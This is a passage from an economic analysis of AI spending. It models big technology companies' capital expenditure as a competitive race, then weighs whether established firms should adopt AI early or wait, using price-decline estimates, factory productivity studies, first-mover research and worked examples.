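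The largest technology companies also have existing profits to fund their AI investment. Zuckerberg said that Meta was not at risk of going out of business, and Windows Central contrasted its position with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with large advertising profits can survive if its investment fails, while one that depends on new money from investors may not.

Meta has kept the option to delay some of its spending. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in July 2026 that the company was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it is preparing sites and networks now but will wait to decide on servers until it can judge what it needs (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

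Splitting the decision this way can greatly lower the odds of transformation needed to justify building. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, the building and power connection make up about a third of the cost. Suppose each company in the game pays 32 for its site now and 68 for servers only if the transformation comes. Both then expect to profit if the odds of transformation are above 24%, compared with 50% when they buy everything at once. This works only if a company can get servers quickly when it wants them, and in 2026 the newest chips were hard to buy.

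### What each company's spending implies

If a race is driving the spending, the companies' budgets are a poor guide to how productive they expect AI to be. Wachter and Wachter estimate an overall 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity, assuming that the last dollar of investment earns the required return. They repeated the calculation for each of the five companies, assuming that each expects to be the only survivor in 2027 and builds only for its own AI programme.

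The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much each company adds to its 2022 capital, which their model puts at four times the company's spending that year.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billions | Capex 2024–2027, $ billions | Implied rise in productivity | Capital added, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0-fold | 254 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5-fold | 181 |
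| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1-fold | 260 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6-fold | 250 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1-fold | 102 |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7-fold | 1,047 |

Much of Oracle's 6.1-fold rise comes from a small starting point rather than extraordinary confidence. Oracle spent $5 billion in 2022 and $9 billion in 2023. Measured from 2023, its rise is 3.6-fold, the same as Microsoft's.

Amazon's 2.0-fold rise is low partly because its 2022 budget included warehouses. If half of that budget, $32 billion, was unrelated to AI and Amazon kept spending the same amount on such projects each year through 2027, excluding that spending would raise its figure to 3.0-fold. The differences between companies are therefore weak evidence of which one expects the most from AI.

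Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which all run large cloud businesses, each add between $250 billion and $260 billion of capital. The amounts could be similar because the companies are matching their rivals, or because they saw the same growth in demand. More than two fifths of the 2024–2027 spending is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, so the actual amounts may be less similar.

The sole-survivor calculation answers only part of the objection that the companies are racing. It shows that each company's budget could make sense if that company had the market to itself, but at most one of the five can. It also leaves out defensive spending. In the two-company game, a builder at odds of 40% spends 100 on capacity with an expected value of 80, so assuming that the capacity was worth its cost would overstate its value by a quarter.

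### Apple, which spent less

Apple cut its capex to $9 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026, from $12.7 billion the year before. Its capex was less than 2% of its revenue, and Alphabet's was more than five times as large in a single quarter. Apple runs some of its AI on customers' own devices and relies partly on partnerships. Its free cash flow rose by 38% to $136.1 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Motley Fool.

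Apple's free cash flow rose by about $37 billion, and its cut in capital spending accounts for less than $4 billion of that. MacDailyNews credits Apple's restraint for part of the rise, but restraint mattered mainly because Apple avoided the large spending increases that its rivals made.

The game may help explain why Apple could stay out. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and a rival's data centre does not directly replace a phone. With little business at risk, Apple is closer to the newcomer, which needs odds of 50% to join. Alphabet is closer to the threatened incumbent, because people can ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine.

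Apple is still investing in AI. Its research and development spending, which includes chips and AI models, rose by 32% to $45.8 billion, and the increase of about $11 billion is larger than its entire capex. Apple can also still buy capacity or rent models later. Waiting will look like a good decision if AI models become cheap and interchangeable. If the owners of the best models can charge high prices, or if AI assistants make the choice of phone less important, Apple will have saved money in 2026 but weakened its later position. One strong year of cash flow is not enough to tell which will happen.

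### When the capacity has other uses

In the game, capacity is worthless if the transformation doesn't come. Real data centres have other uses, and the more valuable those uses are, the less a race is needed to explain the spending. Suppose each company could recover 50 of the 100 it spends by using the capacity for something else. Both companies would then profit on average from building if the chance of transformation were above 33%, instead of 50%, and each would build whatever the other did if it were above about 14%. If they could recover the full 100, building would never lose money, and companies would have reason to build even without fearing a rival.

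Conditions in 2026 were close to that. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. In July Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute" and that Meta, which was also renting capacity from others, was getting offers for its own at well above what it had paid. He thought it would be foolish to sell everything for a short-term profit, because Meta expected to earn much higher margins on AI run on the same machines.

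Meta also has uses for the extra computing in its existing business. It says better AI models raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 8.3%, and the purchases and other actions that follow by 15.7%. In the second quarter of 2026, its advertising revenue grew by 27%, but its total costs grew by 55%, partly because of legal charges and severance pay. Its free cash flow was $784 million, down from $10.6 billion three quarters earlier. The extra computing is useful to Meta, but these figures do not show that it covers its cost.

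The high rents of 2026 are also a poor guide to what spare capacity would earn after a disappointment. A company would most need to rent out its equipment if demand for AI turned out weak, when its rivals would be looking for tenants too. Owners of surplus fibre-optic cable faced the same problem after 2000, and prices collapsed. If a glut cut the amount each company in the game could recover from 50 to 10, building would again need odds of about 47% to pay off for both. Using the equipment for a company's own products is safer because it does not require a tenant, but those products would have to absorb far more equipment than Alphabet was buying when Pichai described such uses.

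## Should established companies that use AI invest early or wait?

Banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI face the same choice as the companies building it, but with less at stake. They can rent the newest model by the month without buying chips, and cancel if it disappoints. Most of their risk is the cost of changing how they work.

Established companies have reason to wait because AI is getting cheaper, tools are improving, and they can learn from other companies' mistakes. The argument for starting early is that staff need time to learn, and companies have to develop clean records of their own business and routines that suit their customers themselves, because they can't buy them from a supplier.

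### What a year's delay saves and costs

Suppose a retailer can spend $10 million now on an AI system that saves it $4 million a year over the next five years, for a net gain of $10 million. If the system's cost halves within a year, a retailer that waits until then spends $5 million, collects four years of savings and nets $11 million. Waiting is better because the cost falls by $5 million and the retailer misses only $4 million in savings. Waiting a second year would reduce the gain, because even if the cost halved again, the retailer would spend only $2.5 million less and miss another $4 million in savings.

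Experience from starting early can change the result. If it raises savings in the last four years to $4.5 million a year, starting now nets $12 million. Any lasting improvement above $250,000 a year, or about 6%, would reverse the result.

Assuming that the cost halves also overstates the case for waiting. AI software gets cheaper, but the staff time needed to clean up data, train people and redesign work does not. Suppose that staff time accounts for $7 million of the $10 million cost and software for $3 million. If the software costs 80% less a year later, the total falls only to $7.6 million. Waiting then nets $8.4 million, less than starting now. BCG, a consultancy that advises on such changes, has a rule of thumb that 70% of the value of new technology comes from people, processes and organisation, and only 10% from the technology.

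With these costs, waiting a year saves $2.4 million, so delaying is worthwhile only if the system would save less than that each year and take more than about four years to repay its cost. Many AI projects may be that slow. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that large companies are raising their AI spending despite a payback period of five to six years.

Paying for AI by usage further weakens the case for waiting, because a company gets next year's lower price whether or not it starts this year. Falling prices are mainly a reason to avoid multi-year contracts and custom-built models, which lock in today's cost.

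### How fast AI gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% to more than 90% a year, largely because they track different things. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cheapest models that reached a given score on standard tests and found that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year.

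*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted list prices for AI models fell about 40% a year across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the saving came from new models that did more for a similar price, and Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

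A retailer that wants AI to sort invoices, and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, can expect something like the faster declines. If it stays with the same model, it will save little. If it always uses the best model, it will pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and generate more text to reach an answer.

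Switching to a cheaper model can mean accepting worse performance on some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 per million input tokens, against $5 for GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 tests and worse on 14, and was much worse at recalling details from long documents. Small models also tend to do better on standard tests than in real use, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, so estimates based on those tests may overstate how far prices have fallen.

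AI bills have not fallen along with prices. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that the heaviest business users spent about $7,500 per employee a month. Uber capped each employee's AI spending at $1,500 a month after an executive said the gains did not clearly justify the cost. Companies that waited can set such limits from the start and send routine work to cheaper models.

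### What happened to early adopters

The most detailed evidence on early adopters comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links surveys of manufacturers, conducted with the Census Bureau in 2017 and 2021, to records of their performance. The AI they used included machine vision and software that predicts when equipment will fail, all of it older than ChatGPT.

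Better-run companies tend to adopt new technology first, which can make the technology look more beneficial than it is. In a simple comparison, factories that used more AI produced more. The link disappeared after McElheran and colleagues controlled for size and industry, and turned negative when they also controlled for management practices, staff education and equipment. With all these controls, a plant with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

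*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also compared the same companies in 2012 and 2017, which removes differences that stay fixed over time, and found a productivity loss of about 2%. A third method used the fact that plants whose managers did not report a shortage of AI skills adopted more AI. It gave a loss of 44%, but only for plants that would not have adopted AI without those skills, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitised than average, so the result is better read as a warning to unprepared companies than as a typical loss. The method also assumes that managers' AI skills affect productivity only through AI use, which nobody can fully verify. An earlier abstract of the paper called the evidence causal, but the December 2025 abstract does not.

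Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. That is about the size of the initial loss, so it doesn't show that the average early adopter had a net gain by 2021. The growth figures also cover only companies that survived.

Established companies did worse than young ones, and plants at least 25 years old accounted for most of the loss. About half of their loss came from abandoning good management habits, such as making sure shop-floor workers knew the production targets. An office that subscribes to a chatbot has no production line to disrupt, so its loss should be smaller, but it can also abandon useful routines.

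Large technology companies show a similar dip in profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* rates companies by how deeply their annual reports suggest they use AI. Technology companies that barely used it had an average profit margin of 14.4%, those with AI in particular products had 12.4%, and those with AI throughout the business had 17.4%. The groups contain mostly different companies, so the figures do not show how one company's margin changes as it adopts AI. Several companies in the top group, including Microsoft and Meta, also build AI and earn large profits from older businesses. Outside technology, too few companies use AI throughout the business to make the same comparison.

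### Why a few companies report most of the gains

The consultancy PwC surveyed 1,217 senior executives, mainly at large listed companies, about the revenue and savings they attributed to AI. PwC's *AI performance study* (2026) found that 20% of companies captured 74% of this value. On average, a company in that group gained about eleven times as much as one outside it. These top companies were twice as likely to have redesigned their work around AI rather than adding it to existing processes.

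That fits the factory evidence, but PwC chose the leaders by their results, so the survey cannot show whether redesign caused the gains or well-run companies simply both redesign and make gains. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports that only 3% of organisations had met their goals for productivity and savings.

Companies that wait in order to learn from the leaders may find this harder than expected. *The progress is real* (Hale, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that some companies now see returns but still do not know which of their efforts produced them. Rivals can copy these companies' software, but they cannot copy the methods that produced the returns if the companies themselves have not identified them.

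Money alone does not remove the obstacles either. Hale (2026), in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier*, covers a survey in which the main problems were poor data and conflicting priorities, and most bosses thought a larger budget would not solve them. A company can start fixing both problems before it chooses an AI product.

### Do early leads last?

Bain estimates that AI puts $4.7 trillion of company profits at stake by 2035, more than three times what it attributes to the internet over twenty years. In *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026), Bain partner Dunigan O'Keeffe says that a company two years behind "cannot buy its way back". But Bain sells advice to companies that worry about falling behind, and the history of earlier pioneers gives less reason for alarm.

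Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard theory in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). Pioneers can learn faster, secure scarce assets and win customers who find it hard to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer cheaply, wait until the best design is clear, and take over when technology or customers' needs change. Pioneers are often slow to respond to these changes because they have invested in the old way of working.

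Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested whether the first companies in a market have an advantage in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), using historical records of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and their average market share was about 10%. The companies that led these markets early in their growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better in the long run. Earlier studies found larger advantages for pioneers, partly because they left out those that had failed. The growth figures for factories have the same weakness.

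This research covers companies that launched new products, so it applies most directly to a retailer or bank that wants to sell something new with AI. A company that uses AI to cut its own costs does not need to be first in a market, so its advantage has to come from what it learns. A record of which insurance claims turned out to be fraudulent, for example, takes years to collect and stays useful when the company changes models, but skill in using one model may be obsolete within months.

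### When customers get the gain

A company keeps its savings only while its prices stay up:

change in profit per sale = own cost saving − fall in the market price

If a parcel company uses an AI tool to cut its cost by $4 a delivery and its rivals do not, prices barely move and it keeps nearly all of the $4. When its rivals adopt the same tool, they can cut prices to win business. If prices fall by $3, each adopter keeps $1 of the saving, and a company that never adopted the tool earns $3 less on each delivery.

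The retailer in the earlier example could face the same pressure. Suppose its rivals adopt the system after two years and competition then passes all the savings on to shoppers. Over five years, measured against today's profit:

- starting now saves $8 million and costs $10 million, a loss of $2 million;
- waiting one year saves $4 million and costs $7.6 million, a loss of $3.6 million;
- waiting two years saves nothing and costs about $7.1 million;
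- never adopting loses $12 million, because rivals' lower prices cost the retailer $4 million a year for three years.

Adopting early is the least bad choice, although it adds nothing to profit. The investment can look like a failure in the company's accounts even though shoppers benefit from it.

Customers gain most from a company's AI savings when rivals can buy the same tool and buyers can easily compare prices, as in retailing and freight. Companies keep more of the savings when these depend on data that only they have, when regulation limits entry, or when customers rarely switch. A large company's rivals may already be close behind. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at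 22%.

Bain's estimate also depends on who keeps the gains. About $1.1 trillion of the $4.7 trillion is productivity gains that companies keep after customers get their share, and $2.2 trillion is profit from new products. The remaining $1.3 trillion is profit that moves between competitors, which gives a single company a reason to hurry but doesn't increase total profits. About $1.5 trillion of the total goes to industries that supply AI, such as chips and cloud computing, leaving a little over $3 trillion for the companies that use it.

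### What to buy now and what to postpone

The right choice depends on how much the company will gain from AI. The table shows the net result over five years, in millions of dollars, using the retailer's costs of $7 million for reorganisation and $3 million for software. It leaves out the effects of rivals. The last column assumes that new models force the retailer to repeat the whole reorganisation, but that its savings continue while it does so.

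| AI's effect on the company | Saving a year | Start now | Wait a year | Start now and reorganise twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | −5 | −3.6 | −12 |
| Large but ordinary | 4 | 10 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Transformative | 12 | 50 | 40.4 | 43 |

If the effect is small, reorganising is not profitable in either year. The company should rent tools only for the few tasks where the gains clearly cover the fees, and postpone everything else.

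If AI's effect is large but ordinary, starting now is better than waiting unless the chance of having to reorganise twice exceeds about 23%. Models change quickly enough to make that a real risk. A company can reduce it by spending first on things that outlast any one model, such as clean records, staff who can check AI's work, and one or two redesigned processes. It can postpone company-wide changes, custom-built models and long contracts with a single supplier.

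If AI is transformative, it is better for a company to start now, even if it has to reorganise twice. Its existing business may then also be at risk. Bain expects AI to replace much of what companies in customer support, IT services and online tutoring now sell. Such companies should put off long commitments to the old way of working, including office leases, outsourcing contracts and software licences. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had already decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let them build it themselves.
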